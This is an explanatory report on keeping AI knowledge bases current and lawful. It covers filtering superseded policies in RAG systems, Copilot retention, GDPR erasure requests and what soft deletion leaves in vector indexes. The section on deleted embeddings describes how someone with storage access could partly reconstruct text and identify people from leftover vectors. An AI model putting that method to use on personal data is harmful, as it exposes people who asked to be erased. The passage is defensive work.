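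With four language models, VersionRAG correctly answered 84% to 94% of the questions about software, compared with 34% to 58% for plain RAG. For the questions about legislation, the ranges were 68% to 75% for VersionRAG and 21% to 26% for plain RAG.

Stuhlmann and colleagues also tried a much simpler system that labelled each passage with its document and version and filtered by those labels. This raised one model's accuracy on the software questions from about 41% to 85.5%. Their more elaborate structure, without the list of changes, reached 86.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A company with a reliable register of its policies therefore already has most of what it needs for this kind of filtering.

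Enforcing the filter in software is more reliable than telling the model to be careful. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, stored a revoked policy and its replacement in AI agents' memory systems. In one scenario, the old rule let a single reviewer approve a software release and the new rule forbade it. In each scenario, the agent had to choose how to act on an ordinary request. Two systems returned the revoked policy, one by default and the other because the researchers had switched off its filter. On those systems, agents followed the revoked policy in 43.1% of 1,620 trials, and in 37.2% when the prompt also told them to disregard superseded facts. With a filter on the revoked status, they never followed it. The instruction had little effect because the memory systems passed on only the text of the two policies, so the agents could not tell which one was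 superseded.

Shen and colleagues also tested whether the systems could recognize on their own that a policy had been replaced, from ordinary text announcing the change. One marked the old policy as revoked in four of nine scenarios, another in six, and the other three in none. An early version of the researchers' safeguard guessed which policy was older from the order of the search results. In one configuration it guessed wrong, hiding the current policy and showing the revoked one, and agents went from never taking the unsafe action to always taking it.

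The person who approves a policy should record what it replaces. The company could add a required question to its approval form, "Which document does this replace, and from what date?" The board secretary can answer it in seconds on the day of approval, but someone who finds two undated policies years later may need an afternoon to work out which is current.

The filter can fail, so the passage itself should also show the dates when it applied. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) gave models the old text of 50 official recommendations that had since changed, and dated each question either before or after the change. The models barely altered their answers when they had only the dates. Once the researchers also stated the date the old recommendation stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases and the largest Llama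 model in 47 or 50, depending on the format. A label such as "Travel policy, in force from 1 April 2019 to 31 January 2026" is therefore much better than "Travel policy, April 2019".

### Passing the dates to derived copies

The assistant usually reads chunks, summaries, cached answers and its own notes rather than the policy itself, and each of these can remain after the policy is no longer eligible for use in answers.

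Chunks are the easiest to handle. If an identifier links them to the register, one new entry there covers them all. If the system instead copies the dates into the chunks, it has to update every copy when a replacement document arrives, and a failed update leaves some outdated chunks looking current.

A summary or cached answer that draws on several documents should lose its eligibility as soon as any of them does. That date is usually unknown in advance, because policies rarely have a planned end. The system therefore has to record the sources of each summary and answer, and withdraw the affected ones on the day a source is replaced. An agent's notes also need to record their sources, so that an agent that has noted a £140 limit can check whether the 2019 policy it came from is still in force before reusing the note.

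Backups and version histories are easy to overlook. *ContextNest* (2026) describes a system that offers AI agents only published documents and keeps older versions in a separate history. If a search tool indexes the whole storage area, including the history, the old versions reappear in the results.

### When the old rule is the right answer

An auditor who asks "What was the hotel limit in 2023?" needs the 2019 policy. The same filter finds it because the policy was in force from 1 April 2019 to 1 February 2026. The policy's £140 limit also applies to the January 2026 hotel bill in the lawsuit. Searches for both cases can run on the separate collection of superseded policies. In Xu's test, plain similarity search correctly answered 1.7% of questions about a past date, while SmartVector answered 70% correctly.

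Questions about when a rule changed are harder. The limit is £140 in the 2019 policy and £150 in the 2026 policy, but the date of the increase, February 2026, may not appear in either. VersionRAG keeps a list of changes for this reason, and leaving it out lowered accuracy on such questions by 28 percentage points on average.

Destroying old versions on schedule makes these answers less precise. Stuhlmann and colleagues removed versions from the software collection until 26% remained, then asked the system when features had arrived. The share of answers naming the exact version fell from 82% to 20%. But 85% still placed the feature between the right two surviving versions, so the answers were vaguer but not wrong more often. After 2033 the company's assistant could likewise report only that the limit was £150 by 2026. If the schedule allows it, the company can avoid this by keeping one line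 in its register for each destroyed policy, with its dates and main figures.

An old rule sometimes still applies to certain people. Employees who joined before 2015 might keep 30 days' leave while everyone else gets 25. If the company withdraws the old policy from use in all answers, the assistant will give those employees the wrong answer. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2026) included cases like this in the test for *TimelyRAG*, such as students who enrolled before 2021 and follow the old graduation rules. A language model wrote the test's 12,000 questions, in Korean, and the regulations they concern.

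In one test, a strict filter on effective dates did worse than no filter. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how high the right passages ranked, plain keyword search scored 0.21 and the strict filter 0.17, probably because the filter excluded passages whose dates it had misjudged. The researchers' own method, which lowers a passage's rank the further its dates are from the question's, scored 0.28. A filter that used the correct dates, which the researchers knew because they had built the test, scored 0.33.

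This suggests filtering out outdated documents when the policy's owner has entered the dates by hand, and only ranking them lower when software has guessed the dates from the text. Exceptions for particular groups belong in the current policy. If the 2026 leave policy includes the rule for staff who joined before 2015, nobody needs to look it up in the old policy.

### Will better models make this unnecessary?

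A careful person who saw two travel policies side by side would check the dates. In the experiments, larger models handled such conflicts better than smaller ones but still made many mistakes.

Ouyang and colleagues gave each model the current date and the date of every passage, and told it to prefer the latest information. Llama 3.1 70B, the strongest of their three models, answered 93% of questions correctly when it received one passage with the right answer and six irrelevant ones. When an outdated passage replaced one of the irrelevant ones, its accuracy fell to 80% and its share of wrong answers rose from 5% to 16%. The smaller models' accuracy fell more. An outdated passage is much more harmful than an irrelevant one because it appears to answer the question.

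Companies' internal facts may be harder still, since a model cannot know them from training. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li, Khondaker and colleagues, 2026) tests this with DRQA, a set of 568 questions about invented companies, such as how much a supermarket chain has cut its food waste. The model receives one correct document among others that are irrelevant, mistaken or outdated. The outdated documents are six months to three years old, are written in the present tense, and carry no label such as "archived". Ordinary RAG answered 11% to 18% of the questions correctly with five documents, and 7% to 11% with ten.

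These figures are weak evidence of what a good system could do. The models were small, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, and the prompt included a document's date only when the text mentioned it. That makes DRQA closer to a test of what happens when a company discards its metadata. The mixture also included mistaken documents, so nobody can tell how many of the models' errors came from the outdated ones.

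GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, also has trouble with outdated documents. Ahmed and colleagues compiled 317 cases in which official advice on medicine, law, software or online platforms' rules had reversed. GPT-5.5 answered 83 of the medical questions correctly with no documents, but got 74 of those wrong after reading one outdated document. In Shen and colleagues' test, it followed the revoked policy in a third of trials, and results across nine models were unrelated to how advanced the model was. But both tests withheld information that a more capable model can't fully make up for. Ahmed and colleagues showed the model only the old document, and Shen and colleagues didn't tell it which policy was current.

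Stronger models have come out since, and an agent that can open both policies and compare their dates should do better than a model that gets a few passages and one attempt. If both versions carry clear dates, the agent will probably answer the simple hotel question correctly nearly every time. It would still go wrong if its search found only the old policy, or if the company had changed the limit in an email that no document mentions. An agent could also check the company's register before answering. None of these experiments tried this promising design, and it only works if someone maintains the register.

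### What the test documents leave unproved

DRQA and the tests of SmartVector and TimelyRAG all use invented documents. Xu generated 60 policy topics with four versions each, so every topic had a clear history and one right answer. Real folders contain branch copies and half-finished amendments, and departments can disagree about which version applies. Documents that a language model has written to a template may also be more alike than real ones, which would make the versions harder to tell apart. The test designers chose the proportion of outdated documents, so although plain search gave outdated answers 35% of the time in Xu's test, a company should not assume it will see the same rate. Xu also used a simple word-matching search instead of embeddings.

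Ouyang et al. and Stuhlmann et al. used real documents from Wikipedia, software projects and legislation, where somebody has already recorded every version in order. Few companies have done that for their shared drives. The experiments are therefore much stronger evidence that accurate version data improves answers than that an ordinary organisation can produce such data.

### Retention in Microsoft 365

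Microsoft's office software has separate controls for the files that its Copilot assistant reads and for people's conversations with it.

For files, a company can use Microsoft 365 Archive, which moves them to cheaper storage. Green (2026), of Microsoft, announced a preview in March 2026 that let customers archive single files instead of whole sites, and the feature is now generally available. Office 365 for IT Pros explains in *How File-Level Archiving Works for SharePoint Online* (2026) that archiving removes a file from Microsoft's search index, so Copilot cannot use it. The connectors that let Claude and OpenAI's models read SharePoint files cannot reach it either. The company could now archive its superseded 2019 travel policy and keep it until 2033.

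According to Microsoft's *Archive SharePoint files under retention* (2026), administrators can now add an archive action to a retention policy, the software's version of a schedule entry. Lawyers can still find the archived files through eDiscovery, Microsoft's tools for collecting evidence. Microsoft planned to finish the worldwide release by early November 2026, and the feature is off until an administrator sets it up.

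Microsoft describes the action as a way to move inactive files, but a file can be inactive without having been superseded. The 2019 policy may have gone unedited for six years while it was in force, and a setting based on age could hide it from Copilot during that time. Conversely, the policy that the board replaced yesterday may have had many recent readers. For policies, it is safer to archive the old version as part of approving the new one. Archiving also hides the file from Copilot for every question, including "What was the limit in 2023?", so the auditor would need another way to search old policies.

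Copilot conversations have their own retention policies. According to Microsoft's documentation, the system copies each prompt and response into a hidden folder in the user's mailbox, where authorised staff can search them with eDiscovery. When the retention period ends, a job that typically takes one to seven days moves the message to a second hidden folder. It stays there for at least a day, until a later run of the job deletes it permanently. A policy to delete messages after one day can therefore take 16 days to complete. Microsoft warns that the messages a user can see in Copilot do not reliably show what the system still holds, because closing a chat may only hide it.

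A legal hold on the mailbox suspends the permanent deletion. If an employee leaves, messages under a retention policy move to an inactive mailbox that eDiscovery can still search. If the former employee in the hotel case had asked Copilot about the limit in January 2026, and the company's policy had kept conversations long enough, the lawyers could find both her question and the answer.

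## What must be erased when a person asks, and what may be kept?

The former employee who sues over her hotel bill might also ask the company to delete everything it holds about her. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, lets her demand this only under certain conditions, so the company will probably delete some of her files and keep others. Britain kept a nearly identical Article 17 when it left the EU, though British courts no longer have to follow new rulings from the EU's Court of Justice.

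### Six grounds and five exceptions

A person can demand erasure only on certain grounds. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), a report from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities that enforce the GDPR, lists six:

- The organisation no longer needs the data for the purpose it collected them for.
- It relied on her consent, she has withdrawn it, and no other legal ground applies.
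- She objects to the use of her data and the organisation has no overriding reason to continue, or she objects to direct marketing.
- It used the data unlawfully.
- A law requires it to erase the data.
- It collected the data from a child, with consent, through an online service.

Even then, the organisation may refuse as far as it needs the data for one of five purposes:

- freedom of expression and information
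- a legal duty under EU or national law, or a task in the public interest
- public health
- archiving in the public interest, scientific or historical research, or statistics, if erasure would make that work impossible or seriously impair it
- making or defending legal claims

The organisation has one month to respond. If the request is complex, it can take up to two more months, but it must tell the person so within the first month. If it refuses, it must give its reasons and explain that the person can complain to a data protection authority or go to court. Article 19 also requires the organisation to notify everyone to whom it disclosed the data of the erasure, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. For an AI knowledge base, this could include the contractor that runs the search index. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

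### How a retention schedule answers a request

When a former employee asks the company to delete an old payslip, a clerk can answer her in minutes if the retention schedule states how long payslips are kept, what event starts that period and which law requires it. If tax law still requires the company to keep the payslip, the company refuses, cites the law and tells her when it will delete the document. If the period has ended, the company no longer needs the payslip and should already have deleted it, so it must do so now.

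Without a schedule entry, the company can't give her a legal reason for refusing or tell her when it will delete the payslip, because nobody has checked which law applies or set a date. Malta's data protection authority ordered a vehicle insurer to erase the details of someone who had only asked for a quotation, because it found no law that required the insurer to keep them. Finland's authority fined a private parking company €75,000, partly because it had not deleted data it no longer needed. A court later reduced the fine to €70,000.

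A company cannot create a right to keep someone's data by writing a long retention period into its schedule. Companies commonly cite the Limitation Act 1980 as a reason to keep employment contracts for six or seven years after someone leaves. But the Act doesn't require anyone to keep records, so it supports only the exception to erasure for legal claims, and only for documents that could matter in such a claim.

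The company has an even weaker case for keeping entries that rest on business need alone. It will usually be relying on legitimate interests, a GDPR ground for using data that requires neither consent nor a legal duty. The person can object, and the company must then show compelling reasons to keep using the data. A possible future use is unlikely to be enough.

A valid reason for refusing erasure can also expire. The *Monthly case law digest June 2026* (2026), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), describes the case of Darashev, a Bulgarian police officer. Investigators had suspected him of robbery, then suspended the investigation without charging him. His employer kept the suspicion in his personnel file and, he complained, refused him promotion because of it. The Court ruled on 4 June 2026 that a legal duty could justify keeping such data. The law behind the duty must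 be clear, precise and foreseeable in its effects, and the duty must be proportionate to a public interest, according to the text of the ruling in *CJEU Case C-312/24 / Judgment* (2026), from the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA). If the employer keeps the data for longer than the duty requires, the officer can regain his right to erasure. A company that refuses a request should therefore note when its reason will end, a date that a good retention schedule already contains.

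### What regulators found in 2025

In 2025, 32 data protection authorities examined how organisations handle erasure requests, and the EDPB published their combined results in February 2026. Of the 764 organisations that answered their questionnaire, 431 were public bodies, about half of them local authorities. Almost two thirds of the data protection authorities judged compliance "average", and a few judged it high.

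That verdict may be too favourable. The authorities contacted 7,943 organisations, and fewer than one in ten replied. The EDPB suggests that some didn't reply because they had no procedure for erasure requests or feared an investigation. Nine authorities ran formal investigations, in which organisations had to respond, but these covered only a handful of organisations each.

The report identifies seven recurring problems. Organisations lacked a written procedure, trained staff too little, told people too little about the right to erasure, misapplied the exceptions, struggled to set retention periods, left personal data in backups, and presented weak anonymisation as deletion. None is specific to AI, but several would get worse in a knowledge base.

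One organisation assumed that the right to erasure didn't cover personal data in emails, and many excluded backups without giving a reason. An organisation that can't list where it keeps its ordinary files is unlikely to be able to list the chunks and summaries made from them. One organisation took the longest retention period for any of its activities and applied it to all of them. Others had no written retention periods and left staff to decide, request by request, whether the organisation still needed the data. The EDPB praises organisations that keep a "data deletion matrix", which lists each type of data with its retention period, as a records manager's retention schedule does, and adds the legal basis.

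Weak anonymisation is a particular risk for AI knowledge bases. Some organisations masked part of the data or replaced names with codes, which does not count as erasure if others can still work out who the person is. If the company replaces the former employee's name with "Employee 417" throughout its knowledge base but leaves a passage about "the only area manager in Leeds", anyone who asks the assistant about the Leeds area manager will still find information about her.

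Most organisations have had little practice with erasure requests. About 70% of those that answered received fewer than ten a year, and employees and job applicants were among the groups less likely to ask. Some organisations therefore send their staff fake requests to test the procedure. A company with an AI assistant could do the same for an invented employee, then check a month later whether the assistant still gives out information about him.

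### What German regulators require of RAG systems

The Datenschutzkonferenz's October 2025 guidance applies the GDPR's principles to RAG. It isn't law, but the authorities that issued it also enforce the GDPR in Germany. It assumes a system with a vector index that one organisation runs on its own computers. It leaves out systems that query files through other software interfaces, so it doesn't settle how those principles apply to live search.

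Personal data must be accurate, so the organisation has to check regularly that its documents are good, current and complete. If an old staff list still names the former employee as the contact for the Leeds office, the assistant will pass on false information about her. The model may also answer from its training when that conflicts with the documents, so the guidance suggests instructing it to use only the documents. The guidance also warns that adding a web search will regularly fail these requirements, because the organisation can't vouch for what the search finds.

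Under the principle of purpose limitation, an organisation that collected data for one purpose can't freely use them for another. The guidance raises the question of whether turning a text into embeddings still serves the original purpose. For example, the personnel department has the employee's home address so that it can post documents to her. An index that lets colleagues search for people who live near Leeds serves a different purpose. The guidance recommends separating the data by function and giving staff roles that limit what they can search. It also warns that the model may combine data from the documents with what it learned about the same person in training. These controls don't prevent that, and the answer may not show that the model has done it.

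The limit on storage is easier to meet. Each entry in the vector database has its own address, so the organisation can delete one person's entries and use its usual routines for deleting expired data on both the documents and the database. Before splitting documents into chunks, organisations should also remove or anonymise personal data that the assistant doesn't need, according to the guidance.

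People can exercise their rights, including erasure, over users' questions, the system's answers, the source documents and the vector database. Deleting a document without its embeddings is not enough. In *Anbindung eines RAG-Subsystems an ein KI-System mit Sprachmodell*, Bavaria's data protection commissioner (BayLfD) considers embeddings to be personal data in most cases, because a similarity search can reveal what the original text was about.

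By contrast, the Datenschutzkonferenz says that how to exercise these rights over language models themselves is largely unsolved. This is the strongest legal argument for keeping staff files in a knowledge base and not using them to train a model.

### Personal data inside a model

The right to erasure applies to a model only if the model contains personal data. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the request of the Irish authority, the EDPB concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, although some developers had argued that they are because they hold only numbers. Such a model is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting those data from it, or obtaining them by asking it questions, is insignificant, taking into account all the means that people are reasonably likely to use. Authorities have to decide this for each model, and a developer who claims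 anonymity needs documents to prove it.

If a developer trained a model unlawfully, an authority can order it to erase some or all of the training data or, where proportionate, the model itself. A company that uses someone else's model should make an appropriate check that the developer trained it lawfully. The Datenschutzkonferenz adds that connecting such a model to a knowledge base does not make the unlawful training lawful, but RAG may be one of the measures that reduce the risk to people.

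For the company with the travel policy, the opinion matters most if it fine-tunes a model on its own files. Suppose it uses ten years of staff emails, including the former employee's. When she asks for erasure, the company has to show either that nobody could get her data out of the model or that an exception applies. If it can't, the surest remedy is to retrain the model without her emails, which may be expensive. Leaving them out from the start is much cheaper.

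### One request, file by file

Suppose she left the company on 30 June 2030 and sued in December 2031. On 1 March 2032, while the case is still running, she asks the company to delete everything it holds about her. It has until 1 April to respond, or until 1 June if it can justify an extension. The company runs one assistant for all staff and another for personnel officers, which reads staff files.

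| File | Decision | Reason | When it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel claim and the emails about it | Keep | Evidence in her lawsuit | When the legal hold ends |
| Employment contract | Keep | She is suing under it, and could bring other contract claims until mid-2036 | 30 June 2037 |
| Payroll records | Keep | Tax law requires them for several years | Year by year, on the scheduled dates |
| Written warning from 2027 | Delete | The schedule keeps warnings for one year after an employee leaves | Now, eight months late |
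| Photograph and profile on the staff website | Delete | She has withdrawn her consent | Now |
| Travel procedure she wrote | Keep, with her name removed from most copies | The company needs the procedure but rarely her name | Seven years after its replacement |

The company should remove all six from both assistants, except the nameless copy of the procedure. An exception allows it to keep a file for a particular purpose, such as defending a lawsuit, but not for a personnel officer to read out of curiosity. The EDPB criticises organisations that lawfully refuse erasure and then do nothing to limit access to the data. The payroll records can stay in the payroll system and the evidence in a separate store that only the lawyers can open.

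The exception for legal claims excuses an organisation from erasing data but doesn't make its use of the data lawful. The CJEU held this on 18 June 2026 in a case about NTH Haustechnik, a German heating company that had gone into a former employee's private eBay account to prove she had sold its goods. An organisation therefore also needs an ordinary legal ground for using the data, which for the hotel claim would probably be its legitimate interest in defending itself.

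Her name on the travel procedure is a harder question. BayLfD warns that the file information in Word and PDF files regularly includes the author's name, and that these names are themselves personal data. But in diplomatics, the writer of a document is part of the proof that it is genuine. The company could keep her name in a restricted register, where an auditor can find it, and replace it with her job title in the copies the assistant reads. If she also objects to the register entry, the company will have to explain why anyone still needs to know who wrote a procedure that the board approved.

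Colleagues also mention her in hundreds of emails. The company can't declare them all out of scope, though it may have reasons to keep many of them, such as a contract she negotiated. Searching for her name, nickname and email address will find these emails more completely than asking the assistant, because a retriever returns only the closest few passages. Her own questions to the assistant are also in scope. If the log still holds her January 2026 question about the hotel limit, it belongs with the evidence, and the company should delete the rest of her questions unless it has a reason to keep them.

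The company also has to tell recipients, such as the software supplier that hosts the index, what it has erased. Its reply to her should list the files it has kept, with reasons. The company needs to keep a brief record of the request so that it can delete the files again if restoring an old backup brings them back.

Once the lawyers release the hold in June 2034, the company has no reason to keep the hotel claim, which was due for destruction under the schedule at the end of 2033. It should delete the claim without waiting for her to ask again. The deletion will happen only if somebody recorded the refusal and the event that would end it.

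### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

A court can also forbid an organisation to delete data that its users have asked it to erase. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI, claiming it infringed their copyright when it trained its models. On 13 May 2025 Ona T. Wang, a US magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve the output logs it would otherwise delete. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), she wanted to know whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement.

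OpenAI normally erases a deleted chat within 30 days. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that the court's order stopped this for ordinary ChatGPT subscriptions and most business customers who use OpenAI's programming interface, but not for ChatGPT Enterprise or customers whose data OpenAI never stores. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan's *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, a law firm's blog post, notes that the order expressly covered data that users had asked OpenAI to delete and data that privacy laws required it to erase. OpenAI asked the judge to reconsider, but she refused within days because she thought it was too early to weigh the order's burden against its benefit.

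The broad duty ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that the judge approved on 9 October. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and had to continue preserving the output of certain accounts. It said that only a small, audited legal and security team could open the stored data. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the judge told OpenAI to hand over 88 million output logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected texts. She postponed a decision on whether to penalise the company.

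The agreement excluded European conversations, so the two sides never had to resolve whether the GDPR allowed OpenAI to keep deleted chats under an American court order. The GDPR's exception for legal duties covers only duties under EU law or the law of a member state, so the order doesn't qualify. OpenAI could have invoked the exception for legal claims, but it would have had to show that it needed the deleted chats of millions of Europeans to defend itself, while telling the American court that the demand for such chats was unnecessary.

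Maatman and colleagues advise companies to build systems that can pause deletion by user, region or product. The register for a knowledge base should therefore record where each person's data came from and which hold applies to that person. If a company can only pause deletion for everyone at once, a lawsuit by one person will make it break its deletion promises to everyone else.

American state law gives a narrower right to erasure than the GDPR. The California Consumer Privacy Act lets people ask a business to delete personal information that it collected from them, whereas the GDPR also covers data that came from others. The business has 45 days to respond, which it can extend once by another 45, and it has more grounds to refuse than under the GDPR. California's law has fully covered employees since 2023. Most other states with general privacy laws exclude them, so the former employee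 would have no such right against an employer in Virginia, for example. California's law is more explicit than the GDPR about AI, since a 2024 amendment specifies that personal information can exist in an AI system capable of outputting it.

### The baptism register

In *Bisdom Gent* (C-12/25), the Court of Justice is considering what counts as erasure in a record that its keeper considers permanent. A Belgian man whose parents had him baptised as a child asked the Diocese of Ghent to remove every reference to him from its registers and archives. The diocese noted that he had left the Church and struck out his details, but they remained legible. The Belgian Data Protection Authority ordered the diocese to erase them. The diocese appealed, and the Belgian court asked the Court of Justice whether the right to erasure applies to such a register and whether a note in the margin could satisfy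 it.

EU bishops argue that the baptismal register records a historical and sacramental event, not whether the person belongs to the Church today, according to The Catholic Herald's *EU bishops defend baptismal records against GDPR right to erasure* (2026). An archivist would recognise the argument, since a genuine record of the man's baptism doesn't become false because he regrets it.

On 1 October 2026 Advocate General Laila Medina gave the Court a non-binding Opinion, summarised in the CJEU press release *Abogada General Medina* (2026). She considers that the man can in principle object to the entry, and that the Church must then show compelling reasons to keep it. One possible reason is the need to avoid baptising anyone twice, since a person can be baptised only once. The Belgian court would have to weigh this against his reasons for asking and the effect of a refusal on him, including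 any distress.

If the Church loses on that point, it could still rely on archiving in the public interest, but Medina reads that exception strictly. The archive must serve society as a whole, rest on a legal duty to keep records, and give public authorities or the public some form of access. Few company knowledge bases would meet these conditions. A company that wants to keep its former employees' files for a future history of the firm would probably have to get their consent or anonymise the files.

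Medina also rejects crossing out the data but leaving them legible. If the Church has no right to keep the data, it must make them unreadable as far as necessary to prevent anyone from easily identifying the man. It needn't tear out the page, and it can keep the fact that a baptism took place at that church on that date. Companies could use the same method for records that also concern other people. The minutes of a grievance meeting could still show that an employee appealed and won after her name is removed, as long as the remaining details don't identify her.

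The distinction would also matter for software, although Medina was writing about a paper register. If a company marks a former employee's chunks as withdrawn so that the assistant skips them, but an administrator can still read the text, the company has done something close to what the diocese did. InfoVaticana's *El Tribunal de Justicia de la UE resolverá en 2027* (2026) reports that the Court will rule in 2027.

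## Does deleting a document remove it from an AI system?

When a company deletes a former employee's 2027 written warning at her request, the letter disappears from the personnel folder within seconds. The AI assistant that personnel officers use may still hold most of its contents. The software indexed the letter years ago, and officers have asked about it since, so parts of it may now exist in eight other places. Deleting the file removes the text from only one or two of them.

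### One letter and its copies

| Copy | What deleting the file does | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Chunks | Removes them at the next synchronisation, if the software passes on deletions | The whole text, in pieces |
| Embeddings in the vector index | Usually only marks them as deleted | The numbers, on disk |
| Cached answers | Nothing | An answer about the warning, until the cache expires |
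| Summaries | Nothing | A line such as "received a warning in 2027" |
| Agent memory | Nothing | A note about the warning, which the agent may copy into later notes |
| Logs | Nothing | The question, the answer and often the retrieved passage, word for word |
| Backups | Nothing | Everything, as it stood on the day of the backup |
| Fine-tuned model | Nothing | Traces in the parameters, and the training file |

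Whether deleting a document from a folder also removes its chunks from the AI system's index depends on the connector, the program that copies files from the folder to the index. Some connectors check only for new and changed files, so a deleted file's chunks stay in the index. A company can test its connector by adding an invented letter to the folder, deleting it a week later and then asking the assistant about it.

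Summaries and agent notes are harder to delete because they are new texts with their own names and locations. If the system recorded the sources of each one, which it also needs to do to withdraw outdated answers, the company can list everything that drew on the warning. Without that record, somebody has to search for the employee's name, and the search will miss a note that mentions only "the disciplinary matter in Leeds". The system only has to stop using an outdated summary, but the company has to delete one that contains erased personal data or have the system rewrite it from the remaining sources.

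A company can keep most of a document's text out of its logs by recording the identifier of each retrieved passage instead of its words. Anyone checking the log can still see that the assistant used the passage, but they can't use the identifier to read it after it has been deleted. The logged answer may still quote the passage.

The order of deletion matters too. If the company clears the index while the letter is still in the folder, the next synchronisation will put the letter back in the index. If it clears the agent's notes before the index, the agent can write the same note again. It's safest to delete the original file first and clear the caches and notes last.

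### Why a vector index keeps what it has deleted

Comparing a question with every embedding in a large collection is slow, so many vector databases use a hierarchical navigable small world (HNSW) graph, which links each embedding to several others close to it in meaning. A search starts at a fixed entry point, moves to whichever linked embedding is closest to the question, and repeats this until it finds nothing closer. The upper layers of the graph contain few embeddings and long links, so the search can cross the collection quickly before it searches more closely in the lower layers.

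Each embedding is therefore both a possible result and part of the route to others. If the software removes the embedding of the warning, it also removes the paths that ran through it, and a search may no longer find a neighbouring letter that is still there. The easy solution is to keep the embedding and flag it, so that searches still pass through it but omit it from the results.

*How Should We Evaluate Data Deletion in Graph-Based ANN Indexes?* (Yamashita, Amagata and Matsui, 2025) compares flagging with cutting the entry out and with rebuilding the graph from the remaining data. The tests repeatedly deleted and added entries in HNSW indexes. Flagging took by far the least computation, but flagged entries piled up in memory and searches became less accurate with each round. Cutting entries out lowered accuracy at first, but accuracy then levelled off. Rebuilding kept accuracy highest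 and took the most computation.

The proposed compromise for systems that need high accuracy is to flag deleted entries and rebuild the index only when accuracy is about to fall below a chosen level. That makes sense for search, but an index that stays accurate could keep a flagged letter for a year. For personal data, the company would have to schedule rebuilds to meet the erasure deadline. A personnel department with a few thousand letters could easily rebuild its index every night.

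*Graph-based Nearest Neighbors with Dynamic Updates via Random Walks* (2025) describes deletion from the graphs used in large indexes as much harder than insertion and heavily dependent on rules of thumb. But researchers keep finding better methods. *MERIT* (2026) tests several that remove entries from HNSW and similar graphs in place, with up to half the entries deleted. Some databases also run a clean-up job that physically removes flagged entries later. A buyer should ask the supplier when that job runs and whether it removes the embedding itself.

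### What someone could learn from a deleted embedding

In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) loaded 5,000 Wikipedia passages into each of three systems and deleted 500 to see what soft deletion leaves behind. ChromaDB, an open-source vector database, no longer returned the deleted entries, but all 500 embeddings were still in its storage and practically identical to the originals. The type of index they tested in FAISS, a search library, has no delete function, so an application can only hide entries. The evidence for the third system, Weaviate, is weaker because they couldn't read its storage format. They inferred that its embeddings persisted because its files grew after the deletion.

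The researchers then used an existing model that tries to turn embeddings back into text. They scored its output from 0 to 1 by how much of the original wording reappeared in the same order. The Wikipedia passages scored 0.207 on average. When they added enough random noise to overwhelm the embeddings, the output still scored about 0.073, because any two pieces of fluent English share some words. The model had therefore recovered some information from the deleted embeddings, but its output was far from the original text.

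Names and places matter more than wording to the people concerned. From 98 biographies of living people, the model recovered 25.5% of the personal names and 46.4% of the places. Some of these could have come from similar passages still in the index, so the researchers also tested the 50 deleted records whose details appeared nowhere else, and recovered a detail from nine of them. The model had learned from Wikipedia-style text, which probably makes details about people with Wikipedia biographies easier to recover than details about people without them.

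The model recovered 49.9% of surnames from invented patient records, but no dates of birth or record numbers. It recovered almost nothing from 100 real intensive-care notes, which were full of doctors' shorthand, and scored below 0.01. Further training on medical text, including notes from the same collection, raised the score to 0.077, and a different way of generating the text raised it to 0.232 on the records the researchers retained. An attacker without such notes to train on would probably do worse. However, the embeddings of the real notes remained on disk, and someone who copies them now can try again later with a newer model.

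Chakraborttii and colleagues also say that an attacker needn't know which embedding model the victim used. Their evidence is that the reconstructed text was close in meaning to the original when measured with three other models. This shows that the reconstructions were good, but not that the method works on other models' embeddings. When they tried the method on embeddings from OpenAI, the score was 0.020.

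Deletion protected photographs less than text. The researchers deleted one picture of each of 158 people and compared its leftover embedding with those of the remaining pictures. This identified the right person 99% of the time. If the company ever indexed the former employee's staff photograph and still has other pictures of her, the photograph is therefore a more pressing case than her warning letter.

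All of this requires read access to the database's storage. An administrator has that access, and a thief with a backup or anyone who finds a badly configured cloud folder might too. Such a person can usually read the live files as well, and may find the text of deleted chunks beside the embeddings if the database also leaves deleted text in storage. The leftover embedding does the most harm when the company has removed every other copy, as the former employee asked.

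### Is soft deletion erasure in law?

Chakraborttii and colleagues argue that soft deletion may breach the GDPR. They say that erasure must be verifiable and irreversible and must extend to backups, but the source they cite, the EDPB's *Guidelines 5/2019 on the criteria of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020), contains no such rule. The guidelines cover requests to search engines to remove a link from the results of searches for a person's name. The EDPB explains that removing a link from these results normally leaves the data in the search engine's index and cache, and that full erasure is necessary only in exceptional cases.

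The guidelines thus allow something like soft deletion, but only for a search engine that links to other people's websites. The company can't rely on that because it wrote the warning letter and holds the original.

Other sources support the researchers' conclusion better. The EDPB's 2026 report on erasure makes a non-binding recommendation that organisations verify an erasure and be able to demonstrate it. Its 2026 guidelines on blockchains state that technical impossibility does not excuse failure to comply with the GDPR. Bavaria's regulator considers most embeddings of personal data to be personal data. A company that has only flagged the embedding of the warning as deleted therefore probably still holds personal data about her.

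### Destroying the key

Chakraborttii and colleagues propose making the embeddings left on disk unreadable instead of rebuilding the index. Each person whose data the system holds has a separate encryption key. When someone requests erasure, the software encrypts their embeddings and destroys the key. In the team's tests, this took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 embeddings, and the reconstruction model then recovered nothing.

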